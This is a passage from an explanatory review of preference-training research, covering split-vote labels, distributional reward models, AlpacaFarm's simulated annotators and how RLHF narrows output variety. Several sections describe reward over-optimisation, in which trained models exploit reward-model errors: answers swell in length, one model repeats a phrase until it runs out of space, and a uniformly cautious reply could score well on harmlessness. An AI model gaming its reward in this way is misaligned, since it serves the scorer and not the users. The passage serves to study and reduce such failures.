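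The score gaps shrank as disagreement grew. For attitudes to authority, the typical gap was 0.42 with unanimous labels, 0.23 with a 75 to 25 split and 0.01 with a 55 to 45 split. An exact fit would have given gaps of infinity, 1.10 and 0.20 respectively. The gaps were probably so small because each reward model received only six or seven updates. This under-training makes the formula's predictions less extreme. At a β of 0.1, a gap of 0.23 gives the favoured answer about 91% of the output, compared with 99.998% for a gap of 1.10.

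With the weakest penalty tested (β = 0.001), the model trained on unanimous labels gave the majority's answer the higher probability on 92% of new questions. The figure was 93% with the 75 to 25 split and 70% with the 55 to 45 split. With β = 0.2, all three results were between 47% and 58%, so training had hardly moved the model towards the majority's answer.

This broadly supports the prediction that only a nearly even vote makes much difference, although the researchers ran each setting once and the tuned models often put little probability on either permitted reply. The reward models trained on the closest split preferred the majority's side on only about two-thirds of new questions. With so weak a penalty, the language model could commit firmly to whichever side scored higher, and that side varied from question to question. The 70% therefore does not mean that the model kept a 30% minority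 on each question, and a user who asked the same question many times might still get only one side.

A model may still be able to give an answer on request that it no longer gives by default. To test this, Dierking and colleagues asked the tuned models to answer according to each side in turn. After DPO with a penalty of 2, GPT-4.1 mini could follow both instructions on more than 80% of questions, but with a penalty of 0.05 it could do so on fewer than 25%. In the fine-tuned copies of Llama, success on this test fell from 88% to 0.9%. Brief training in recognising which answer expressed which side raised it to 95%, but most copies still gave one-sided answers by default.

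Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a distributional reward model, which estimates both how good people think an answer is on average and how much their opinions vary. One version gives each answer a mean and a variance, then uses two answers' distributions to predict how many annotators will call a tie, slightly prefer one answer, or significantly prefer one. Another version predicts how many annotators will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, and treats the answer as divisive if it predicts both 1s and 5s. These models can distinguish a poem that everyone rates 3 from one that half rate 1 and half rate 5, even though both average 3.

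To test whether the models could identify divided pairs, the researchers used the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small score gap as the sign of division, and these models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 even when trained on every label. The best distributional models reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 higher than ordinary models on each dataset. They predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the ordinary models did.

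An AUROC of 0.65 still means ranking the two pairs in the wrong order about a third of the time. Detecting a divided pair can affect variety only if developers use the information, for instance by removing the pair or treating it differently in training. Zhang and colleagues did not train a language model this way.

### Training that keeps more of the minority's share

Slocum and colleagues' own remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts of the drift penalty separate settings. It maximises

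average of r(x, y) + α · H( π ) − β · H( π, π₀ )

where α rewards variety and β rewards resemblance to the starting model. With the same two answers as before, the best model gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective. Setting α to 1 makes the output match the vote, except that the starting model still has a weakened influence. If β is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, a 60 to 40 vote gives the winner 98% of the output when α is 0.1, 88% when it is 0.2, 73% when it is 0.4 and 60% when it is 1.

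Soft Preference Learning has an effect similar to raising a model's sampling temperature, but it spreads probability over whole answers while keeping better answers more likely than worse ones. Raising the ordinary temperature makes unlikely words more likely at every step, and a single misplaced word can ruin a long text.

The researchers compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO by training Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts and measured how much the answers varied in meaning, content and logic. They also used three measures of quality, including how often a model judge preferred the answers over those of an older GPT-4. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs of measures. It also beat every other sampling method they tried on six of the nine.

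Their example is a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. DPO twice produced a story about a Dr Amelia caring for her father. With α set to twice β, the new method produced one story about a Dr Alanna and her mother and another about a Dr Emma Hughes and her younger sister. DPO at a temperature of 1.4 also varied the characters, but one of its stories broke down into fragments of computer code.

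Variety also helped on hard mathematics problems. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, models trained with Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than models trained with standard DPO when given 128 attempts at each problem. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely method usually works.

Xiao and colleagues also add an entropy term to make the trained model's answers match the preferences in the reward model. Their method reduced the mismatch, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. A perfect match would give a divergence of zero, so both models were still some way from the proportions they were meant to reproduce.

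Methods like these make the source of the labels matter more. If α is 1 and the reward model fits the votes well, training on people's labels in the goldfish example produces 40% free verse, while training on a decisive judge's labels produces none. Rewarding entropy can preserve a division only if the labels record it. Slocum and colleagues did not test this, because they did not compare human and judge labels on the same pairs.

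Dierking and colleagues propose a method that does not rely on the labels. The developer must decide how often each point of view should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from those proportions. In two small experiments, the penalty moved the model's answers on one cultural value closer to the chosen proportions while the model learned to favour one side of another value.

Matching the vote is not always desirable. Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked best between the ordinary objective and full proportionality, and that quality began to fall when α was too high. They suggest that noise in the labels may be one reason. Annotators in HH-RLHF disagree about 37% of the time, and if much of that is error, giving extra weight to the majority removes some of it. If 20% of annotators choose an answer because they miss a false claim in it, a model that matches the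 vote will repeat the claim one time in five, while ordinary training with β at 0.1 will reduce that to about one time in a million. But the same training would also make a style of poem that 20% of people sincerely prefer just as rare.

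## What AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators showed

The formula for split votes treats a label that is wrong by chance exactly like one that records a minority's taste. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) put both kinds of variation into model-written labels in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for testing training methods without paying people for every label. They compared the results with those from one consistent judge and from people. They wanted simulated labels that affected training the way human labels do, and found that a single consistent judge didn't supply them. Their models are several generations old, but later researchers have reused their data and copied their practice of flipping a quarter of the labels.

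### Where the labels came from

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, on 10,000 example answers. They sampled two answers from the tuned model for each of another 10,000 instructions, then collected labels from crowdworkers, a pool of simulated annotators and a single model judge.

The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and earned 25 cents a pair. The whole set cost about $3,000, enough for roughly one label per pair. The workers were told to consider their own aesthetics as well as helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, and that they "might prefer one poem over another poem".

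The pool had 13 simulated annotators, each an OpenAI model with its own prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used an older model, Davinci003. The prompts differed in their worked examples, how many pairs the model judged at once and the format of the verdict. Two of the GPT-4 prompts included an explicit preference, one for long answers and one for short ones. All 13 ran at temperature 1, so the same annotator could give a different verdict if it judged the same pair again.

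For training, the researchers also reversed 25% of the pool's labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. They did this by replacing half the labels with random ones, half of which were wrong. This also halved the cost, because no model had to judge those pairs.

The single judge was one of the pool's GPT-4 prompts, run at temperature 0 with no flips.

The two length prompts produce disagreement like that between people with different tastes, while the flips are pure noise. Other differences within the pool are harder to classify. For example, when Davinci003 and GPT-4 choose different answers, the weaker model may have misread one of them.

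### How much the labels varied

Dubois and colleagues measured variance as the share of cases in which one label for a pair differs from the majority of three others from the same source. It is 0 if the labels always agree and 0.5 if they are random, with even odds.

| Source of labels | Variance | Over-optimisation | Win rate after training, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
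| Pool with 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| Pool without flips | 0.26 | No | Not tested |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

These variances are easier to interpret if we assume that every pair has a more popular answer and that each label favours it with the same probability. A probability of 80% gives a variance of 0.26, as in the pool without flips. Reversing a quarter of the labels lowers the probability to 65% and raises the variance to 0.43, the measured value. The crowdworkers' variance of 0.35 corresponds to a probability of about 73%. On this assumption, flipping about 12% of the pool's labels would have matched the crowdworkers' variance, and flipping 25% made the pool noisier than they were.

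The crowdworkers' variance of 0.35 doesn't show which pairs divide people. They would get the same figure if they agreed completely on 30% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. The variance also doesn't separate differences in taste from noise, because nobody compared the crowdworkers' labels with their own earlier ones. For the single judge, it measures only how consistently the judge repeats its own labels. The 0.10 that remained at temperature 0 may come partly from the order of the answers, which the researchers randomised.

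Measuring agreement with people would not have revealed these differences. The pool without flips matched the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, and a held-out crowdworker did so on 66%. One of the GPT-4 prompts reached 68%.

### When training goes too far

Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model on each source's labels and used it in three ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and returns the highest-scoring one. Expert iteration, a form of rejection sampling, fine-tunes the language model on answers chosen this way.

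AlpacaFarm measured each model's win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which a judge preferred its answer to Davinci003's. The reward model's scores kept rising as the models trained for longer or sampled more answers. With human labels, and with labels from the simulated annotator pool after some were flipped, the win rate rose at first and then fell even as the reward scores rose, which is called over-optimisation. With labels from the single GPT-4 judge, the win rate never fell.

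The difference affected which method looked best. The single judge rated picking the best of 1,024 answers much higher than PPO. When crowdworkers supplied the labels and judged the outputs, PPO won 55% of its comparisons and best-of-1024 won 51%, and picking the best answer worked best with about 16 to choose from.

According to the researchers, contradictory labels make a reward model a less accurate copy of the preferences behind them, so it gives some poor answers high scores by mistake. Such an answer may not appear among 16 samples, but it probably will among 1,024, and the reward model will then pick it. The preferences from a single GPT-4 prompt are easier to copy, so a reward model trained on them makes fewer of these mistakes.

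However, GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts in the single-judge condition. If GPT-4 overrates some feature of an answer, training can exaggerate that feature without lowering the win rate. The absence of over-optimisation shows only that the reward model copied GPT-4 well. People judged only one PPO model trained on the single judge's labels, and it came from early in training, so it is unclear whether they would have kept preferring its answers as training continued.

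### Noise rather than taste

To find out which kind of variation caused the decline, Dubois and colleagues repeated the best-of-n test, adding flips and multiple annotators separately. Without flips, win rates kept rising with more samples, whether one GPT-4 prompt or all 13 annotators supplied the labels. With flips, even the single prompt seemed to produce over-optimisation, though the effect was strongest with all 13 annotators.

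The differences between the 13 annotators are the closest thing in the study to differences in taste, and on their own they did not cause over-optimisation. The study is therefore much more informative about random error than about the lasting disagreements that a single judge would remove.

The choice of flip rate also weakens the comparison with people. The researchers tried rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. The pool therefore resembled people in this respect partly because of tuning. By the calculation above, a 17.5% flip rate would already give a variance of about 0.39, higher than the crowdworkers' 0.35, but best-of-n did not over-optimise at that rate.

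So the crowdworkers' inconsistency may not fully explain why their labels led to over-optimisation. Their preferences may have been harder for a small reward model to learn than those of the OpenAI models. This inference is tentative, since it assumes equal odds on every pair and the two experiments had different judges.

### How a consistent judge could narrow outputs indirectly

Dubois and colleagues measured win rates but not output variety, and one can't be inferred from the other. A model can lose variety while its answers improve, and it can produce many different bad answers. But the over-optimisation result suggests that a consistent judge could reduce variety whichever answers it prefers, because developers who use one get no warning to stop training.

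Best-of-n shows how much this could matter. The divergence between its outputs and the starting model's is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,024. Best-of-16 returns answers from roughly the top sixteenth of the starting model's range, as the reward model ranks them, and best-of-1024 from roughly the top thousandth. A developer who relied on the single judge would see a reason to choose 1,024, while one who relied on people would stop near 16. The answers in that top thousandth could still differ from one another, so the loss of variety would depend on what the reward model rewards.

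For PPO, the researchers set β, the strength of the drift penalty, to 0.02 with human labels and to 0.002 with the flipped pool labels. They note that suitable values depend on the scale of the reward model's scores and on when training stops. Noise shrinks the gaps between scores, so noisier labels call for a smaller β, which cancels some of the noise's effect. Predictions about variety that hold β fixed may therefore overstate the difference between label sources in practice.

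### Which models people preferred

The last column of the table shows how crowdworkers judged models trained on each source's labels. The starting model had a win rate of 44%. PPO raised it to 55% with human labels and to 50% with the single judge's labels. With the flipped pool labels, it was 43%.

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between 43% and 44% could easily be due to chance. The five-point lead of human labels over the single judge is about twice the standard error of that lead. These standard errors account only for the choice of test instructions, not for how much the result would change if the researchers trained the model again.

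Training on the single judge's labels produced a better model than training on the noisy pool's, and Dubois and colleagues conclude that the more faithfully a simulator imitates people's variability, the worse the models it trains. They recommend a single consistent judge for anyone who wants to use the trained model and not just compare methods. Random flips are therefore a poor way to protect variety, although they may not be the only cause of the 43%, because the pool also included ChatGPT and Davinci003, which were weaker judges than GPT-4.

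The pool itself, however, scored PPO with flipped pool labels at 46.8% and the starting model at 36.7%, a ten-point improvement that people did not see. The simulator was better at ranking methods. The researchers trained and tested each method once in simulation and once with people, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Without the models they had not trained themselves, such as GPT-4, the correlation was 0.94.

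Models trained on human labels may also have had an advantage because the people who judged the final models came from the same small group that had labelled the training pairs. A model that learned this group's particular tastes would do well even if other people didn't share them.

### A selected crowd with a taste for length

The crowdworkers' judgments were already more alike than an ordinary group's. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 candidates a test of 25 pairs and kept the 16 who agreed most often with the researchers' choices. Each of the 16 agreed on more than 70% of pairs. The researchers later dropped one whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time.

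Guessing between two options would produce a match rate of one half, so the dropped worker may well have been careless. But a careful worker who disliked the long answers that GPT-4 favoured could have had a similar rate. Screening by agreement removes unusual tastes along with mistakes, even when the instructions invite people to follow their own preferences. The variance of 0.35 therefore comes from a screened group, and the original 34 would probably have disagreed more.

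Crowdworkers and the pool of simulated annotators also both preferred longer answers and answers with lists. Crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the pool 64%. When only one answer contained a list, crowdworkers chose it 69% of the time and the pool 63%.

Training on either kind of label amplified the preference for length. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Best-of-16 sampling raised the average to 565 with human labels and 571 with pool labels. PPO raised it to more than 600 with both kinds of label in the early stages, where PPO performed best. Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the starting model gave a single sentence naming work, money, relationships, health and family. After PPO, it wrote a numbered list explaining each cause.

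If a model answers most questions with a long numbered list, its answers have become more alike in form. As with typicality bias, using human annotators instead of a model judge would not have prevented this. The researchers also found two biases specific to the simulated annotators, one towards the answer shown first and one towards answers written by the judge's own model. They randomised the order of the answers to deal with the first bias, and trained all their methods on the same data so that the second bias would not favour any one method.

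### Over-optimisation without flipped labels

Most later studies that build on AlpacaFarm use its instructions but replace its 13 annotators with a reward model that Dubois and colleagues trained on the crowdworkers' labels. This "gold" reward model stands in for human annotators. Researchers train a smaller reward model on the gold model's labels, optimise a language model against the smaller one, and check whether the gold score falls. The gold model always gives the same answer the same score unless researchers add noise.

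Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran such experiments with 0%, 25% and 35% of the labels flipped. Some of their reward models led to over-optimisation even with no labels flipped. In best-of-n sampling, however, over-optimisation was hard to see without flipped labels, as in AlpacaFarm, even though the researchers drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

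Their remedy was to train five reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data, and to mark down answers whose scores differed across the five. One version used the lowest of the five scores, and another subtracted a penalty for differences among them. Both versions prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. Combining the reward models improved final performance by about 30% with no labels flipped and 75% with a quarter of them flipped.

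The five reward models disagreed much more when some labels were flipped. All five learned from one judge's preferences, so their disagreement reflects the uncertainty that the labels leave in the scores, not differences in taste.

The same study gives examples of over-optimised answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a model trained against a single reward model repeatedly described it as a "major hub" until it ran out of space. Coste and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to favour length regardless of content. This repetition occurred within one answer, and the study did not measure whether separate answers to the same prompt also became more alike.

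Flipping a quarter of the labels became a convention. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses the same rate with AlpacaFarm's data to resemble real-world data more closely. Random flips resemble human disagreement only in amount, because they are as likely for a question with one correct answer as for a choice between two poems.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found severe over-optimisation without any label flips. They used the gold reward model to label answers from a small model, trained an even smaller reward model on those labels, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak penalty (β = 0.0001). In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the trained model's divergence from its starting point passed about 200. Repeating the process with new labels on the latest model's answers reduced the over-optimisation,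 but some remained after four rounds.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports over-optimisation in a similar test. Its gold reward model was trained partly on 20,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The gold model then relabelled those comparisons to train a smaller reward model. PPO over-optimised earlier than it did with a larger dataset, which the paper attributes to the smaller reward model's lower accuracy.

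Together, these results show that consistent labels do not by themselves prevent over-optimisation. It happens whenever the reward model imitates the judge poorly enough and the language model is optimised strongly enough against it. Noisy labels make the imitation worse, but so do a small reward model and a shortage of data. In AlpacaFarm's single-judge condition, the reward model was probably accurate enough for the amount of training that Dubois and colleagues tried.

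### The same method with human and simulated labels

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, used AlpacaFarm's simulated preferences and compared them with its human ones. Their training method, Pairwise Cringe Loss, makes the chosen answer more likely and lowers the probability of each word in the rejected answer relative to other words the model might have used. The loss has less effect once the chosen answer is much more likely than the rejected one. In a second round, the tuned model writes four new answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a new pair.

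After the first round, models trained on human preferences had a win rate of 52.0%, compared with 50.6% for those trained on simulated preferences. After the second round, the win rates were 54.7% and 54.5%. By this measure, the noisy simulated labels therefore did almost no harm, whereas human evaluators had rated PPO trained on those labels 12 points below PPO trained on human labels.

Simulated annotators judged this comparison, and their ratings had also shown an improvement from PPO that people could not see. The near-equality may reflect the simulated annotators' preferences, and it does not measure whether the two sets of models were equally varied.

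### A measurement of variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, point out that the AlpacaFarm study did not evaluate output variety. They measured it on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions, and used AlpacaFarm's released models for the second. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared the answers in wording and meaning, using the same kinds of measure that Karouzos and colleagues later used. They also counted how often one answer contradicted or implied another.

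RLHF made answers to the same prompt substantially less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. It also made answers to different prompts more alike on some measures, but the effect was smaller. The preference labels for both tasks came from people, so the narrowing occurred without a model judge. But Kirk and colleagues did not train matching models on a single judge's labels for comparison.

AlpacaFarm's design could allow that comparison. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the crowdworkers' labels and another on the single GPT-4 judge's labels, then sample many answers to each prompt from both. They would need to use the same β and number of training steps for both copies to isolate the effect of the labels. They would also need to repeat the experiment with these settings tuned separately for each set of labels, because a developer who trusts a consistent judge may train for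 longer.

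## Models trained on AI feedback compared with models trained on human feedback

Lee and colleagues trained one model on a judge's labels and another on people's labels, using the same prompts, pairs of answers and algorithm. They asked people which model's answers were better, but did not measure how much each model's answers differed from one another, so the experiment does not show whether the source of the labels affects variety. The studies that do measure variety compare models that differ in much more than the source of their labels.

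### Equal in quality

Lee and colleagues used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation and giving harmless ones. The human labels for summaries came from OpenAI, and those for conversations came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They trained copies of PaLM 2 Extra-Small and used the much larger PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Both models are now several generations old.

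For each prompt in the first two tasks, three people ranked one answer from each model, without ties. Both kinds of training made answers longer, and length can sway evaluators. Summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on the judge's labels. The researchers therefore also estimated what the win rates would have been for answers of equal length.

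| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

People had no significant preference between the two trained models on either task. In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, the model trained on human labels had a win rate of 55%, compared with 50% for the model trained on a single judge's labels.

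For the third task, people marked each reply as harmless or harmful, because many replies were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. They marked 88% of replies as harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either kind of training. Since the raters did not judge helpfulness, a model that gave the same cautious reply to every awkward request could have scored well.

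None of these figures measures variety. The evaluators saw only one summary of each post from each model, so a model that writes the same good summary every time would win as often as one that writes a different good summary each time.

Lee and colleagues also read summaries from the two models side by side and found many of them similar. The model trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as an age of 20 for a post's author who had not mentioned one. The model trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or repeated stock phrases, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?", a question that was not in the original posts. In a small blind test on 70 examples, people ranked the summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and their rankings showed no significant difference between the models.

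The stock ending is the only observation in the study that bears directly on variety, since using the same closing line for different posts makes the summaries more alike. The line might come from the judge's preferences or from the starting model, which had learned from summaries on Reddit. The researchers did not count how often either model used such lines.

### What a graded label can record

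Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on the judge's graded labels, such as 0.6 to 0.4. The loss on such a pair equals the average loss on a hundred human labels split 60 to 40. A judge that gave rhyme 0.6 on every pair of goldfish poems would therefore have the same effect on the reward model as labels from a population in which 60% of people prefer rhyme. If developers instead recorded only the winner of each pair, the reward model would learn that rhyme always wins. A single judge with graded labels can preserve a division between people if its probabilities match their votes.

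Lee and colleagues did not test that condition. To check the judge against people, they rounded its labels and counted how often the winner matched one person's choice. For summaries, they used only pairs on which the human annotator had been highly confident, and with the best instructions the judge matched 78% of those choices. They compare this with the 73% to 77% rate at which people agreed with one another, but the comparison favors the judge if the human figure includes pairs that people were unsure about. They also chose the judge's instructions by its performance on such tests, so the instructions for summaries were chosen using clear cases, while the argument about variety concerns contested ones.

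*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) plots PaLM 2 Large's graded labels for pairs of answers in a planning dataset and finds that modest levels of confidence can dominate. But a label near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that people would disagree about the pair.

An AI judge's labels can look like split votes partly because its choice depends on the order of the answers. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries in a pair, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and 94% of those choices were for the first position. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did this in 56% of cases, usually favouring the second position. Averaging the two results pulls the label the reward model receives towards 0.5, even if every human reader would prefer the same summary.

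The judge's reasoning can also hide its uncertainty. In the version that did best on summaries, the judge wrote an explanation, always choosing the most likely next word, and then gave its probabilities. Those probabilities depend on that one explanation, and a different one might have led to a different verdict. Sampling several explanations and averaging the results reduced agreement with people, so the researchers kept the single explanation.

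Even a perfectly accurate label of 0.6 would probably have preserved little variety in this experiment, because the penalty for drift was weak (β = 0.05). Under the formula for split votes, a 60 to 40 label would reduce the losing answer to about one output in 2,000, if the two answers started equally likely and training reached its optimum. Human labels with the same split would preserve no more variety. The two trained models could still have favoured different answers, but each should have kept only one answer on pairs like this.

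### A stronger judge or a better teacher

A model trained on AI feedback may differ from other models because it learned from a more capable system, whether or not that system's verdicts were uniform. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Developers usually fine-tune a model on a teacher's answers before they train it on a judge's preferences. In popular open datasets at the time, the teacher was GPT-3.5 and the judge was the stronger GPT-4.

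The researchers trained several open models in two ways on requests from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In the usual procedure, they fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests, then used DPO with GPT-4's preference labels on the other 90%. In the alternative, they fine-tuned the model on GPT-4's answers to all the requests, with no preference labels. GPT-4 then judged the answers from both versions against those of an older OpenAI model.

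Fine-tuning a model on GPT-3.5's answers and then training it on GPT-4's preferences could raise the win rate by more than ten percentage points over the fine-tuning alone. But simply fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, the preference stage added little or nothing. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from using a stronger model as the judge than as the teacher.

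A narrow set of outputs after AI feedback could therefore reflect imitation of a strong model. This is more likely with Sharma and colleagues' pairs, because each contained one answer from the teacher and one from the model in training. If the judge usually preferred the teacher's answer, the labels mostly trained the model to write more like the teacher. People shown the same pairs might well have chosen the same answers.

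The study compares AI feedback only with fine-tuning, though, not with human feedback. The researchers warn against applying their conclusion to RLHF, partly because people may write hurried example answers but still recognise better ones. Their explanation also doesn't account for all of Lee and colleagues' results. When a judge of the same size as the model in training supplied the labels, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. In the version without a reward model, the starting model itself judged replies for helpfulness, so there was no stronger model to imitate, yet the trained model won 66% of comparisons.

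Sharma and colleagues include a small simulation in which preference training did narrow the outputs. Among 100 possible answers, the teacher's centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Training the student on preferences, with β at 0.1, improved its answers, but imitating the teacher produced answers that were better on average and more varied. All the preference labels followed a single true ranking, so no version of the simulation had annotators who disagreed. The simulation therefore shows how preference training can produce less varied outputs than imitation, but not how much of the narrowing depends on who supplies the labels.

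### Variety lost with human labels

The loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues found with human labels was in their summarising task. Their initial measurements on AlpacaFarm's models showed no meaningful differences. They suspect that the measures, designed for answers of about a sentence, work poorly on longer ones.

The RLHF model's summaries varied less in wording and meaning than those of the fine-tuned model it started from, mostly among summaries of the same post. The two models did not differ meaningfully on the measure based on contradictions between summaries. The pattern held for models of several sizes from a second family.

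They also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model, without any reinforcement learning. Across posts, the summaries picked this way were about as varied as the fine-tuned model's own, or more so. The reward model had learned from the same human labels in both cases, so its preferences alone cannot explain the loss of variety across posts, and something about the reinforcement learning contributed to it.

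When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, variety among summaries of the same post fell, and so did quality. This conflicts with the theory of split votes, under which a stronger penalty should preserve more of the starting model's variety. They offer no theoretical explanation. The formula describes a model that has reached the best possible solution, and theirs may have been far from it. The result is at least a reason to measure a real model's variety rather than predict it from β.

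Training on a single judge's labels would have to cause a larger loss than this to suggest that consistent grading makes outputs less varied. Kirk and colleagues used human comparisons from the same OpenAI project as Lee and colleagues did in their summarising experiment, but neither study compared the variety of models trained on human labels with that of models trained on AI labels.

### Variety lost with AI labels

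Karouzos and colleagues tracked how varied the outputs of Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers published intermediate versions, were through each stage of training. They compared the Think branch, which reasons step by step before answering, with the Instruct branch, which answers directly. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the untuned model's variety in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks.

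| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

Most of the Think branch's loss of variety came before preference training, when its developers fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from only two teacher models. The Instruct branch started from that narrowed model, and further fine-tuning on answers from a wider range of sources raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the original. The choice of example answers can therefore affect variety more than the preference stage does.

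DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think. Only the Instruct data included pairs judged by a GPT model. In the Think data, a large model supplied the chosen answers and a small one the rejected answers. Instruct's greater loss of variety could mean that model judges narrow outputs, but the Instruct data also added conversations of several turns, and the two branches were already very different before DPO.

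Karouzos and colleagues think the earlier stage explains the difference better than the DPO data. Think's answers were already so alike that the chosen and rejected answers were both close to what it usually wrote, so DPO had little contrast to learn from. Instruct's answers were still more varied, which left DPO more variety to reduce.

The researchers' explanation is plausible but untested. DPO removed about 37% of the variety that Instruct had left (23 out of 62) and about 11% of Think's (4 out of 38), so Think's smaller loss wasn't only due to its having less variety to begin with. The mechanism they describe could produce that gap, but so could a difference in the labels. Training both fine-tuned models on both sets of pairs would help separate these two explanations. It still wouldn't compare a model judge with people, because neither branch had a version trained on human labels.

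A third branch applied reinforcement learning directly to the untuned model, without fine-tuning or DPO. On average it kept 93% of the original variety. The version rewarded for working code kept 88%, and the one rewarded for following instructions about form kept 99%. A program that runs code or counts the words in an answer is about as consistent as a grader can be, yet these models remained varied. Such a program passes any answer that meets the requirement, without ranking the answers that pass.

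Some of that variety consisted of mistakes. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, this third branch answered 50% to 61% of questions correctly, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

### Counting only the good answers

If training removes bad answers, users may lose nothing when total variety falls. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measured effective semantic diversity, which counts only good answers that differ from one another. Preference-tuned models scored higher on this measure than models that had only been fine-tuned.

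Their first test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each gave a description of some input data but did not say what the program should do with it. Every model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on all the test inputs without an error and returned something, and two programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results. The score is

number of different valid programs ÷ number of programs written

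Suppose a fine-tuned model writes 32 programs, and 10 are valid, but only 9 of those are distinct. It scores 28%, the share of the 32 programs that are both valid and distinct. A preference-tuned model might write 24 valid programs out of 32, with 15 of them distinct, and score 47%. The second model repeats itself more, but it gives someone looking for ideas six more distinct, valid programs.

Preference-tuned models scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on diversity than fine-tuned ones. Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates, by 1.3 standard deviations. Their overall score was higher because they produced more valid programs, and a program could count as valid without doing anything useful.

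For creative writing, the researchers used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate each story's quality and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The effective difference between two stories was

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

Two stories, each of quality 0.5, with a similarity of 0.4 would score 0.15. If training raised the quality of both to 0.9 and their similarity to 0.7, the score would rise to 0.24 even though the stories had become more alike. Preference tuning raised the effective score by about 1.5 standard deviations while lowering the plain difference between stories by about 2.4.

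The result for stories depends on quality ratings from a single model, GPT-4.1 mini. If it underrates a style that many people enjoy, stories in that style add little to a model's effective score. A model trained on labels from a similar judge could stop writing in that style and still improve its score. The programming test doesn't have this problem because it checks whether each program runs.

In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, the effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 overall. Among correct answers, it fell from 1.7 to between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the tasks where the researchers could check correctness. This loss is modest, but taste matters least on tasks with checkable answers. On the PRISM prompts, many of which concern contested questions, the Think branch lost 78% of its variety, and without an answer key the researchers could not tell how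 much of the loss was errors and how much was legitimate views.

### Why these comparisons do not isolate the labels

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) measured variety in models trained on human feedback and in models trained on AI feedback. They had each model simulate many different people. In one task, up to 150 simulated people each said twice which colour they associated with a word. The researchers compared the difference between one person's two answers with the differences between people's answers. In the other task, the simulated people judged which animals or politicians were most alike.

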